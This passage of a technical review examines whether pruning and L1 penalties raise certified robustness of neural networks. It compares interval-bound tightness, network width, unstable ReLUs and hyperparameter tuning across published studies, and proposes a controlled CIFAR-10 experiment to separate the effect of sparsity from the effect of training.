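| 30% | by score | 98.05% | 93.50% | 96.75% | 96.10% | 94.15% |

Selection by score was never worse than random selection, but there is little evidence that pruning improves on the unpruned network. The unpruned network did better than the 10% pruned one in all five columns and was never worse than the 30% pruned one. Pruning 20% by score did better than no pruning in three columns, equally well in one and worse in one. Every figure is a multiple of 1/154, so the test set probably has 154 images, which would make the differences at 20% no larger than two images. Adding the Wasserstein term improved all five results at 20% pruning, by one to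 five images, but at 10% it lowered the result for the largest contrast change from 94.15% to 89.61%.

These figures measure movement from the network's own prediction rather than from the correct position, so they are not certified accuracy. A network that always gave the same answer would score 100%. Hu and colleagues report that the unpruned ResNet18 located more keypoints correctly but took much longer to verify.

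### Weights that share a sign

*T4V*, by Lin, Ivanov and colleagues, tightens intervals by penalising negative weights more heavily than positive ones. The paper proves that interval arithmetic loses no precision across a series of linear layers if each layer's weights all have the same sign. In its example, two inputs each range over ±0.01, and the first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ + 3x₂. With second-layer weights 5 and −3, the true output range is ±0.08, but interval arithmetic gives ±0.28. Changing −3 to 3 makes the interval exact, but only because the true range grows to ±0.28.

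In Lin and colleagues' trained networks, almost all negative weights ended up near zero, so the penalty also produced near-sparsity. More verification runs finished in time, but standard accuracy usually fell somewhat. The paper's "verifiability" measure counts runs that end in a counterexample as successes, so it is not the same as certified accuracy.

### What retraining leaves open

Most of these comparisons change the training as well as the neurons. Grafted networks are fine-tuned for 100 extra epochs, and Chen and colleagues describe no dense network that received the same fine-tuning. Random grafting is a partial control because it replaces the same number of ReLUs. On MNIST, it raised certified accuracy to only 12.0%, compared with 82.3% for grafting the chosen neurons, so extra training is unlikely to explain most of the gain from the chosen neurons. For CNN-B, random grafting reached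 42.5% certified accuracy, which was about two fifths of the full improvement, and either the extra training or having fewer ReLUs could be responsible.

Stability can account for large gains only when the verifier leaves many images undecided, as it does after adversarial training. With adversarial training, Li and colleagues got their highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from network slimming, which removes channels, but under certified training at 2/255 slimming did less well than magnitude pruning. The grafting experiments all start from adversarially trained networks, so they cannot show why weight pruning also raised standard accuracy under certified training. Grafting one copy of a certified-trained network and pruning the weights of another, with equal fine-tuning for both and for the dense network, would test this directly.

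## L1 penalties, network width and tuning in current certified training

The pruning and grafting studies deliberately changed weights or neurons. In current certified training, the closest thing to a sparsity setting is the coefficient of an L1 penalty, which researchers tune by trying values along with many other settings. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) tuned six certified training methods this way in *CTBENCH*, and Kaulen and colleagues later retuned four of them, but neither study pruned any weights.

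Both use CNN7, a network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers. On CIFAR-10, it has about 17 million weights and 230,000 ReLUs.

### L1 weights by method and radius

The table gives the L1 weights, in millionths, that Mao, Balauca and Vechev selected. PGD refers to adversarial training. TAPS propagates intervals through the first part of the network and runs an attack through the rest. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

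| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 50 |
| IBP | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| SABR | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| TAPS | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| STAPS | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| MTL-IBP | 10 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 50 |

All six certified methods use an L1 penalty in four of the settings but not at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues used an automated search to choose the L1 coefficient from a range of 0.01 to 100 millionths. In their published sample configurations for SABR and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, it ranges from 1.1 to 4.8 millionths at 2/255 and from 0.08 to 0.66 millionths at 8/255. Both studies therefore ended up with less L1 regularization at the larger radius.

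Xiao and colleagues used the L1 penalty to speed up verification, but Mao, Balauca and Vechev used it mainly to limit overfitting. They searched for a penalty weight at which performance on training and validation images roughly matched.

Their adversarially trained networks also show that a penalty of this size is not enough to make a large network verifiable. For MNIST at radius 0.1, the L1 weight was 10 millionths, half of what Xiao and colleagues used, and the verifier certified none of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. Xiao and colleagues certified 82% with the penalty alone. Even in a sample this small, ten failures in a row would be practically impossible if the true share were near 82%. The most obvious difference is size, since CNN7 has about 37 times as many ReLUs on MNIST as the network Xiao and colleagues used.

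### The effect of the penalty alone

Mao, Balauca and Vechev isolate the effect of the L1 penalty only for IBP training. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the non-zero penalty weight that gave the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, they tried only one non-zero penalty weight. The last column gives the standard deviation of certified accuracy over three runs of the tuned method.

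| Setting | Standard / certified, no penalty | Standard / certified, with penalty | Change in certified accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.92 / 98.21% | 98.87 / 98.26% | +0.05 | 0.03 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.52 / 93.56% | 98.54 / 93.82% | +0.26 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.81 / 55.45% | 67.49 / 55.99% | +0.54 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28% | 48.31 / 34.36% | −0.92 | 0.28 |
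| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 25.68 / 19.04% | 26.77 / 19.82% | +0.78 | 0.19 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the gain from the L1 penalty is smaller than the variation between runs. The tuned method averaged 55.32% certified accuracy over three runs, slightly less than the single run without a penalty. Stronger penalties reduced certified accuracy, which fell to 54.11% at a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁶.

The evidence of a benefit is strongest on Tiny-ImageNet, because all three non-zero L1 penalty weights raised certified accuracy by about the same amount. The selected penalty weight also raised standard accuracy, while the share of correctly classified images that the verifier certified stayed at 74%. The gain therefore came from classifying more images correctly, as one would expect from less overfitting.

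This ablation is weak evidence on whether an L1 penalty helps a verifier finish, because the verifier left at most 0.5% of the images undecided for any of the tuned IBP networks. MTL-IBP would be a better test, since the verifier left 3.3% of images undecided at 2/255, and easier verification could still raise certified accuracy by up to 3.3 points. But neither benchmark study reports results with and without the penalty for SABR, TAPS or MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues estimated how much each setting influenced accuracy. Their discussion of the most influential settings covers the loss weights, the training radius, the attack and the early training schedule, but not the L1 weight.

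The interval loss may explain why the best L1 coefficient shrinks at large radii. Most linear layers that Müller and colleagues measured widen intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. This factor depends on the absolute values of the weights, so training on interval bounds already penalises large weights. The penalty grows with the size of the propagated box and the coefficient of the interval loss. Both are much larger at the larger of the two CIFAR-10 radii used by Mao, Balauca and Vechev. The radius of SABR's small box rises from 0.3/255 to 5.6/255, and MTL-IBP's interval loss coefficient rises from 0.01 to 0.5. An extra L1 penalty may then shrink weights that the network needs.

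### How training tightens interval bounds

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures how much precision interval propagation loses. It defines tightness as the width of the smallest box that contains all true outputs, divided by the width of the box that interval propagation computes. Tightness is 1 if no precision is lost and close to 0 if the computed box is much too wide.

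For example, suppose two linear neurons each copy an input x with radius ε, and the output is twice the first neuron minus the second. The output equals x, so its true half-width is ε. Interval propagation adds the absolute contributions and gives 3ε, so tightness is 1/3. If the second neuron is pruned, the output becomes 2x and both half-widths are 2ε, so tightness is 1. Pruning narrows the computed interval but makes the network twice as sensitive to its input.

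In a two-layer linear network, interval bounds are exact only if, for each input and output, all non-zero paths between them have the same sign. Zero weights remove paths, which makes this condition easier to satisfy. For ReLU networks, Mao, Müller and colleagues calculate tightness with every ReLU fixed in its state on the unaltered image. On a small MNIST network, the result differed from the exact value by at most about 0.5% for radii up to 0.05, and by 2.2% at a radius of 0.1.

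They also prove that, for linear networks and under conditions on the gradients, the part of the IBP loss caused by the perturbation increases tightness. The table shows results for four-layer ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. IBP-R is adversarial training with a weak interval term, and its accuracies come from the original publication.

| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Standard / certified, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Standard / certified, 8/255 |
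|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% / – | 0.007 | 69.3% / – |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 / 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4 / 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 / 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2 / 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 / 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2 / 31.0% |

IBP training made intervals nearly exact but greatly reduced standard accuracy. At radius 2/255, the network with the highest certified accuracy had a tightness of only 0.033, so a good complete verifier does not need tight intervals. Mao, Balauca and Vechev also found that certified accuracy rose steadily as tightness fell across their six methods at small radii. At larger radii, the relation was unclear.

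### Width and depth

Li and colleagues argued that pruning tightens bounds because it leaves fewer weights. The theory of Mao, Müller and colleagues supports this for networks at the start of training. In a two-layer linear network with d hidden neurons, each input reaches each output along d paths. With random weights, the magnitude of the sum of the paths' signed contributions grows as √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows as d. Tightness is the ratio of the first to the second, about √(π/(2d)), which is 0.056 for 500 hidden neurons and 0.155 for 65. It falls much faster with depth, because roughly every two layers multiply it by another small factor.

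After training, however, wider networks did better. Mao, Müller and colleagues used IBP to train versions of CNN7 with between half and 16 times the usual width. As width increased, the share of training images certified by intervals rose steadily, though by less each time, while tightness slowly fell. Among networks with 3 to 13 layers, this share peaked at seven layers and then dropped.

On test images, doubling or quadrupling the width of CNN7 raised certified accuracy in 10 of 11 comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The exception was IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where certified accuracy fell from 34.17% to 33.98%, although the text describes an improvement in all settings. Many of the gains are no larger than the variation between training runs. But if width made no difference, there would be only about a 0.6% chance of at least 10 rises in 11 independent comparisons.

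When Kaulen and colleagues tuned each architecture separately at 2/255, the results were less uniform. The double-width network again did well, but for SABR the standard CNN7 produced more than half of the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. The verifier had only 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured smaller networks.

### Wide networks can have few non-zero weights

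These results don't necessarily conflict with the case for pruning, because a wide network can have few non-zero weights. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, while a neuron's interval depends on the sizes of its incoming weights. Suppose two consecutive layers have 100 neurons each, with 10,000 weights between them. Doubling the width of both layers gives 40,000 weights, and pruning 75% of these leaves 10,000 again. Each neuron in the second layer then has 50 incoming weights on average instead of 100. If the remaining weights and the incoming intervals are as large as before, the average interval in that layer is half as wide as in the original network.

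Mao, Müller and colleagues prove a similar result. Suppose the data have d values per input but vary in only k independent directions. A linear network can compress them into k hidden neurons and reconstruct them perfectly. But if these directions are random and d is large, interval propagation through the two layers widens the input box by a factor of about 0.64k. For k = 100, that is a factor of 64, while the smallest box containing the true outputs is about 8 times as wide as the input box. With d hidden neurons, the network can copy each value, and the box does not widen.

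The copying network is wide but sparse. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, each of its two layers has 3,072 non-zero weights out of 9.4 million. The narrow network with 100 hidden neurons has about 307,000 non-zero weights per layer. In this example, width helps because it makes a sparse solution possible. A classifier does not have to reconstruct its input, so the theorem does not prove that trained wide networks work this way.

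Testing this would require three networks trained with the same loss and tuned equally well: a standard one, a wide one, and a wide one pruned to the standard number of non-zero weights. Mao, Müller and colleagues compared only unpruned networks in their width experiments.

### Inactive and unstable ReLUs

Certified training produces many inactive neurons without any pruning. Müller and colleagues measured this for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using interval bounds.

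| Training | Active on the unaltered image | Stably inactive | Stably active | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 73.2% | 25.6% | 1.18% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.67% |
| PGD | 36.5% | 19.3% | 15.2% | 65.5% |

IBP training makes activations sparser on unaltered images, but SABR hardly does. Mao, Balauca and Vechev found 35.8% of neurons active after ordinary training, almost the same as after SABR. SABR differs from adversarial training mainly in that far more of its ReLUs provably keep their state throughout the box. Loose intervals probably exaggerate the share of unstable ReLUs after adversarial training.

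The verifier can ignore all connections of a stably inactive ReLU. If the shares were the same in every layer and independent between layers, only about 7% of the connections between two hidden layers would matter for a given image in the IBP network (0.268²), compared with 14% for SABR and 65% for adversarial training. Certified training thus simplifies verification of each image in much the same way as pruning, but the weights can't be removed because other images activate other neurons.

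A network can have more inactive neurons and still be more accurate. On MNIST at radius 0.1, Mao, Balauca and Vechev found that TAPS and MTL-IBP deactivated more neurons than IBP but had higher standard and certified accuracy. All these methods also use an extra loss term early in training that balances active and inactive ReLUs, so the interval loss alone does not determine how many neurons are inactive.

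For unstable ReLUs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they report a lower limit from 50 random perturbations per image and an upper limit from interval bounds. MN-BaB is a complete verifier.

| Training | Unstable ReLUs | Certified by interval methods | Certified with MN-BaB | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97–1.26% | 54.22% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16–1.69% | 49.92% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
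| TAPS | 1.00–1.68% | 28.22% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| SABR | 1.37–2.82% | 12.12% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| STAPS | 1.32–2.64% | 0.72% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53–3.42% | 0.62% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

MTL-IBP has the most unstable ReLUs and the highest certified accuracy. Its network has at least about 3,500 unstable ReLUs per image, more than twice as many as the adversarially trained MNIST network that Xiao and colleagues could barely verify. Interval propagation proves almost nothing about the MTL-IBP network, but MN-BaB leaves only 3.3% of the images undecided.

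Neither benchmark study reports how many weights end up near zero, but a pruning experiment gives indirect evidence. When Xu and Singh pruned half the weights of SABR networks without retraining, certified accuracy fell much less at 8/255 than at 2/255, so the network trained at the larger radius depended little on those weights. This is consistent with larger boxes pushing weights more strongly toward small values.

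### How far tuning moves certified accuracy

Mao, Balauca and Vechev tuned mainly for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for a Pareto front, the set of configurations where neither standard nor certified accuracy can be raised without lowering the other. They trained 300 configurations per method and setting, used fast incomplete verifiers to compare them, and ran a complete verifier only on a selection of the best. For SABR at 2/255, the front runs from 83.10% standard and 60.03% certified accuracy to 79.90% standard and 64.49% certified accuracy.

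The table gives standard and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the point on each front with the highest certified accuracy.

| Method and radius | Earlier publications | Mao, Balauca and Vechev | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2/255 | 66.84 / 52.85% | 67.49 / 55.99% | 69.18 / 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP, 2/255 | 71.52 / 53.97% | 67.60 / 57.11% | 76.33 / 60.94% |
| SABR, 2/255 | 79.24 / 62.84% | 77.86 / 63.61% | 79.90 / 64.49% |
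| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 80.11 / 63.24% | 78.82 / 64.41% | 79.10 / 64.61% |
| IBP, 8/255 | 48.94 / 34.97% | 48.51 / 35.28% | 50.98 / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP, 8/255 | 46.29 / 33.38% | 48.25 / 32.59% | 49.73 / 34.78% |
| SABR, 8/255 | 52.38 / 35.13% | 52.71 / 35.34% | 54.93 / 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 53.35 / 35.44% | 54.28 / 35.41% | 51.87 / 35.74% |

At 2/255, CROWN-IBP scored 7 points higher than in the earlier publication, without any pruning. Li and colleagues gained about as much by pruning a smaller network trained with a version of the same method. SABR and MTL-IBP each gained less than 2 points, and at 8/255 no method gained more than 1.4.

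The columns differ in more than tuning. Mao, Balauca and Vechev also corrected the handling of batch normalisation. They separate the two effects only for IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3, where the new code raised certified accuracy from 93.10% to 93.18% and tuning raised it to 93.80%. For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues used a different architecture from the earlier publication and left out loss fusion because results were generally better without it.

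At least part of the CROWN-IBP gain comes from greater robustness. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained an earlier configuration with their own code, its attack accuracy at 2/255 was 57.82%, below the tuned network's certified accuracy of 60.94%.

The choice of complete verifier probably matters little for these comparisons. When Mao, Balauca and Vechev ran two of them on the same CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the results differed on only 15 of 10,000 images. Kaulen and colleagues also recovered most of the configurations on their CIFAR-10 fronts when they cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds.

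Both the tuning and the final evaluation used the test images, which makes the results too optimistic. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate validation images, every front at 2/255 was worse. Results also varied between repeated training runs of the same configuration, with standard deviations of up to 0.5 points.

### The highest certified accuracies

MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracies that Kaulen and colleagues report on CIFAR-10, 64.61% at 2/255 and 35.74% at 8/255. They trained these networks with L1 penalty coefficients of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, respectively, and verified both with αβ-CROWN and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The lead over SABR at 2/255 is 0.12 percentage points, well within the variation between runs.

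At 8/255, SortNet does better, using a different architecture that limits how fast its outputs can change under L-infinity perturbations. In the comparison by Müller and colleagues, it had 40.39% certified and 54.84% standard accuracy at this radius, but only 56.94% certified accuracy at 2/255.

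## Telling the effect of sparsity from the effect of training

Retuning a dense CROWN-IBP network raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about as much as pruning did in Li and colleagues' experiments. Certified accuracy alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a gain came from sparsity or from training.

### Five routes to a higher certified accuracy

| Route | Measurement that identifies it |
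|---|---|
| The sparse network is more robust | The verifier certifies images on which the dense network has a known counterexample |
| Fewer ReLUs are unstable | The undecided share falls because each proof needs fewer subproblems |
| The solver's problem is smaller | The undecided share falls because each subproblem takes less time |
| Pruning regularises a poorly tuned dense network | The gain disappears when the dense network gets the same amount of tuning |
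| The sparse network had an added loss or extra training | A dense network with the same loss and number of epochs gains as much |

These routes can overlap, because regularisation and extra training are possible causes of the other changes, which are greater robustness, more stable ReLUs and a smaller verification problem. For example, pruning could make a network more robust by correcting a badly chosen training setting.

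Comparing the two networks image by image shows how much of the gain in certified images is due to robustness. Suppose pruning raises the number of certified images from 430 to 500 out of 1,000, with 80 images gaining certificates and 10 losing them. Of the 80, the dense network misclassified 35 and had a counterexample on 25, and the verifier could not decide the remaining 20. The pruned network is therefore robust on 60 images where the dense one is not. The dense network may already have been robust on the other 20, as was probably true of most newly certified images in the MNIST experiments of Xiao and colleagues. Running the verifier for longer on the dense network would settle some of them.

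Pruning can speed up verification by making ReLUs stabler, which reduces the number of subproblems, or by making the network smaller, which reduces the time for each one. Telling these effects apart requires recording the number of subproblems as well as the total time. If a proof takes 1,000 subproblems of 0.05 seconds each, it lasts 50 seconds. Pruning could cut this to 20 seconds by reducing the number of subproblems to 400 or the time for each to 0.02 seconds. Li and colleagues found that removing about 30% of the channels roughly halved the verification time of certified-trained networks. They used CROWN, which does no branching, so the saving cannot have come from fewer subproblems. Zeroing scattered weights instead of removing whole channels would save much less time on a GPU.

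### Two training methods, with and without pruning

Li and colleagues ran magnitude pruning on the same architecture under two certified training methods, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion and FastIBP. FastIBP is their name for a form of interval training that Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published in 2021. It uses a special initialisation and extra loss terms to stop the intervals from growing too wide early in training. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255.

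| Training | Dense | Pruned | Effect of pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 43.0% | 50.1% | +7.1 |
| FastIBP | 43.5% | 53.0% | +9.5 |
| Effect of switching to FastIBP | +0.5 | +2.9 | interaction: +2.4 |

Each row uses a single training method, so a change of method cannot explain the effect of pruning. Pruning added 8.3 points on average over the two rows, while FastIBP added 1.7 points on average over the two columns.

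The interaction measures how much the effect of pruning depends on the training method. Here it is 9.5 − 7.1 = 2.4 points, which is too small to interpret. With 200 test images, each effect of pruning has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the standard error of the interaction is about 3.8 points if the errors are independent.

The FastIBP row is also less reliable. Its accuracies are all multiples of half a point, as one would expect from a single training run tested on 200 images, whereas the CROWN-IBP figures are averages of five runs. Four of the five pruning methods gained more under FastIBP than under CROWN-IBP, but all five FastIBP gains are measured against the same dense network. If that network scored two points below a typical run, every gain is two points too large.

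The two rows also involve different amounts of pruning. The best CROWN-IBP network kept 13% of its convolutional weights, which takes nine rounds of pruning, while the best FastIBP network kept 4%, which takes about fourteen. Choosing each pruned network as the best of 16 rounds on the test images also gives it an advantage.

Most of the gain in certified accuracy coincided with better classification of unaltered images. Under FastIBP, standard accuracy rose from 56.0% to 63.5%. The verifier had certified 78% of the images that the dense network classified correctly. At that rate, the higher standard accuracy would account for 5.8 of the 9.5 points gained in certified accuracy. For CROWN-IBP, the same calculation gives 5.5 of 7.1 points.

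Faster verification probably explains little in either row. The dense FastIBP network took 8.42 seconds per image on average, so at most 2.8% of the images can have reached the 300-second limit. Counting all of them as certified would give 46.3%, still well below 53.0%. However, a verifier can also stop early without an answer, for example when it runs out of memory, so a direct count of undecided images would be better evidence.

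The comparison cannot show whether pruning would help a strong dense network, because both dense networks were weak. Kaulen and colleagues list the original FastIBP result for the much larger CNN7 as 66.84% standard and 52.85% certified accuracy. The pruned network of Li and colleagues reached 63.5% and 53.0%, so it only matched that dense network in certified accuracy and had lower standard accuracy. It did so with a small fraction of the weights, which is useful for compression but does not show that sparse networks are better than dense ones.

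### Why pruning adds less in other studies

HYDRA allows the closest comparison across studies, because three groups used it on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

| Study | Training | Network | Training after pruning | Certified, dense | Certified, pruned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 0.67 million weights | many rounds with rewinding | 43.0% | 48.3% | 5.3 |
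| Li and colleagues | FastIBP | 0.67 million weights | many rounds with rewinding | 43.5% | 51.0% | 7.5 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | CROWN-IBP | 2.46 million weights | one round with fine-tuning | 45.5% | 47.0% | 1.5 |
| Xu and Singh | SABR | CNN7 | continued from a trained network | 61.45% | 62.16% | 0.7 |

Pruning with NRS loss added just as little to the SABR networks. CACTUS networks gained more, but their training had already included pruned copies.

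A weak dense baseline may explain the large gains. Shi and colleagues trained on the certified loss alone, which can lower standard accuracy. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned CROWN-IBP, their network with the highest certified accuracy kept more than half of the loss weight on the ordinary loss throughout training. Its L1 coefficient was only 6.6 × 10⁻⁸, so it reached that accuracy without a strong push towards sparsity. Pruning may help a badly tuned network much as a larger weight on the ordinary loss would, by reducing the effect of slack in the bounds.

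But a weak baseline cannot fully explain the gains from pruning. Sehwag and colleagues' dense network was only 2.5 points better than Li and colleagues' CROWN-IBP network, yet pruning improved it much less.

This difference could come from how the networks were trained after pruning. Rewinding lets the sparse network learn from the beginning with narrower intervals, whereas fine-tuning starts from weights that the dense network learned with wider ones. Xu and Singh describe both their baselines as methods that take a trained network, which suggests that they also fine-tuned.

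Architecture may also explain why the results differ, since Sehwag and colleagues used networks without batch normalisation and the other two groups used it. If pruning helped mainly by reducing the number of incoming weights, larger networks should gain more, but the smallest network in the table gained the most. Pruning may also have less room to improve networks trained with SABR, because SABR's small boxes produce less slack.

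We cannot tell from the figures which explanation is right, because the studies differ in too many ways. Besides the differences in the table, Li and colleagues left the fully connected layers unpruned and chose the best sparsity on the test images. Sehwag and colleagues used plain interval propagation for verification, while the other groups used complete verifiers. The results are consistent both with rewinding adding about five points to any network and with rewinding helping only weak networks with batch normalisation.

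### A better-controlled example from reinforcement learning

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, varied pruning and the training objective separately. They trained agents to control simulated walking and running robots. An attacker could change what the agent observed at every time step, but not the robot's state. To change the objective, they added a term that penalised an agent for choosing actions differently when its observations changed slightly.

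The study compared several ways of choosing weights to prune, including random choice, and averaged the results over five training runs. Every result was measured relative to a dense network trained with the added term, which is a strong baseline. For a one-legged hopping robot, pruning improved performance under attack with and without this term, so pruning had an effect of its own in this task. The term made only a modest difference to the pruned agents.

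Pedley and colleagues defined the best sparsity as the level with the highest average of normal performance and performance under attack. It varied by task, from 30–50% for the hopper to 50–70% for a faster running robot. Because they chose the level by its results, the gains at that level have the same selection bias as gains from the best of 16 pruning rounds.

Their measurements also come from attacks, so they do not show whether pruning makes networks easier to verify. The paper proves that pruning fixed weights never raises a certain upper bound on the loss of reward. This is weaker than its title suggests because, as with the Lipschitz bounds for image classifiers, a lower upper bound does not mean a smaller actual loss.

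The bound is also very loose. It multiplies the largest possible reward per step, R, by

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]

and by terms for the network's sensitivity and the size of the attack. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less. For γ = 0.99, a common choice, the formula gives 19,802. The total reward always lies between −100R and 100R, so an attack can never cost more than 200R. The bound says something new only if the remaining terms multiply to less than about 0.01.

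### Controls and what they rule out

Researchers should train the dense and sparse networks with the same loss and try the same number of settings for each. If they try 16 sparsity levels, they should also try 16 combinations of loss weight, learning rate and L1 coefficient for the dense network. Otherwise, the sparse network could score higher only because the dense one was poorly tuned, or because the sparse result was the best of more attempts. If they fine-tune after pruning, they should also train a dense network for the same number of extra epochs.

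A random mask removes as many weights as magnitude pruning but ignores their values. If it improves certified robustness by the same amount, having fewer weights is enough to produce the gain, and if it does worse, the choice of weights matters. The mask must remove as many weights from each layer as magnitude pruning does, or the comparison also tests how the removed weights are distributed across layers. Pedley and colleagues used a special rule to set the sparsity of each layer for their random masks, so their comparison may mix the effect of which weights are removed with the effect of how many are removed from each layer.

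If a small dense network does as well as a pruned network with the same number of weights, the benefit comes from having fewer weights and does not require sparsity. The number of weights between two hidden layers grows with the square of their width, so a dense network with 36% of the original width has about 13% of the original weights between those layers.

Sehwag and colleagues ran a related control by adversarially training sparse VGG-16 networks from scratch. On CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, the network trained from scratch had 45.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 47.7% after magnitude pruning, 49.5% after HYDRA and 51.9% for the dense network. Starting from a trained dense network helped, but sparsity still lowered accuracy. They did not report this control for certified training.

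Comparing the sparse network with a dense one that has the same L1 norm shows whether exact zeros matter or only small weights. The dense network's L1 norm has to be limited during training, since rescaling a finished network leaves its certificates unchanged. In networks with batch normalisation, the limit must also apply to the effective weights, w·γ/σ, where γ is the learned scale and σ the channel's standard deviation, because batch normalisation would otherwise undo any shrinkage of w. Tjeng and colleagues tested the reverse, zeros without a smaller L1 norm.

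Li and colleagues found that the stability loss (NRS loss) added 1.1 points to the magnitude-pruned CROWN-IBP network, but their tables omit a dense network trained with this loss. If the loss also added 1.1 points there, the effects of the loss and pruning would be additive. If the dense network reached 50%, the loss could achieve nearly the whole gain without pruning. Their procedure starts from this dense network, so including it would have required no extra training. The networks with and without the loss should also have the same weight decay.

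Testing with several verifiers and time limits can help show whether a gain comes from easier verification. If it does, the gain should shrink as the verifier improves or runs for longer. Kaulen and colleagues retrained a published SABR network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and certified 46.29% of the images with CROWN, while accuracy under attack was 64.06%. If CROWN were the only verifier used, a sparse version could therefore gain almost 18 points of certified accuracy without becoming more robust. Li and colleagues report results from three verifiers, but only for pruned networks, so we can't tell whether the benefit of pruning depended on the verifier.

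A fast, incomplete verifier can also rank networks differently from a complete one. Among ten MTL-IBP configurations at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.33 between the certified accuracies from incomplete and complete verification. Using an incomplete verifier to choose the sparsity could therefore lead to picking the wrong network.

Choosing the sparsity on separate validation images removes the selection bias, but the final test score still has sampling error. Sehwag and colleagues set aside 10% of the training images to tune their settings, then trained the final networks on the full training set.

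### An experiment that could settle the question

The main question is whether pruning raises certified accuracy when the dense network is already well tuned. An experiment on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 could answer it by combining four factors.

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Training loss | CROWN-IBP; SABR |
| Settings | certified loss deliberately too strong; tuned |
| Architecture | the small network of Li and colleagues; CNN7 |
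| Weights | dense; dense with extra epochs; pruned and rewound; pruned and fine-tuned |

The overly strong version of CROWN-IBP would give no weight to the ordinary loss, and the overly strong version of SABR would propagate intervals through a much larger box than the tuned version does. Fine-tuning would restart the learning-rate schedule so that a small learning rate could not put it at a disadvantage.

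The four factors give 32 combinations, and training each one five times produces 160 networks. The other controls need only two settings, fixed in advance. One is the small network with an overly strong CROWN-IBP loss, where earlier results predict a large gain. The other is CNN7 with tuned SABR, where they predict almost none. In each setting, researchers would add a random mask, a small dense network, a dense network with a limited L1 norm, and NRS loss with and without pruning. This adds 50 networks.

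For every network and image, the researchers would record whether the image is misclassified, has a counterexample, has a certificate or is undecided. They would also record the number of subproblems, the time each took, and the share of ReLUs that are unstable under the verifier's own bounds. They would get these results by running a strong attack and three verifiers (interval propagation, CROWN and αβ-CROWN). αβ-CROWN would have a limit of 100 seconds per image, raised to 1,000 seconds for a random sample of the images still undecided.

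The experiment should use all 10,000 test images. If two networks differ on 15% of them, the sampling error of the difference is about 0.39 points, compared with 2.7 points for 200 images. A standard deviation of 0.5 points between training runs adds an error of about 0.32 points when each version has five runs. The combined standard error is about 0.5 points, so the experiment can detect a true difference of 1.4 points with 80% probability. For an interaction between two factors, the detectable difference is about 2 points. The gains from magnitude pruning and for the SABR networks differ by much more than this, at over seven points and under one point respectively.

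The analysis should compare dense and sparse networks on the same images. The difference for each image would be the share of the five sparse networks that have a certificate for that image minus the share of the five dense networks that do. The average of these differences over all images is the effect of pruning. Repeatedly resampling both the images and the training runs would give a confidence interval. Each dense network and its pruned versions should start from the same initial weights, so that the training runs also form matched sets.

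The computing time is long but manageable. With a 100-second limit, Kaulen and colleagues needed 227 hours to verify their selected SABR networks, or about 21 hours per network on one H100 GPU. At that rate, verifying 210 networks would take about 4,300 GPU-hours, plus time for training, tuning and the longer runs. A 1,000-second limit for every image would take about seven times as long.

| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
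|---|---|
| Weak dense baseline | Pruning helps when the certified loss is too strong, but not after tuning |
| Architecture | Pruning helps the small network but not CNN7, whatever the loss and settings |
| Rewinding | Rewound networks gain, but fine-tuned ones do not |
| Training loss | Pruning helps tuned CROWN-IBP networks but not tuned SABR networks |
| Extra training | Dense networks with extra epochs gain as much as fine-tuned sparse ones |
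| Fewer weights | Small dense networks or random masks do as well as magnitude pruning |
| Small weights | Dense networks with the same L1 norm do as well as sparse ones |
| Exact zeros in chosen places | Magnitude pruning beats the random masks, the small dense networks and those with the same L1 norm |
| Stability loss | NRS loss helps dense networks as much as sparse ones |
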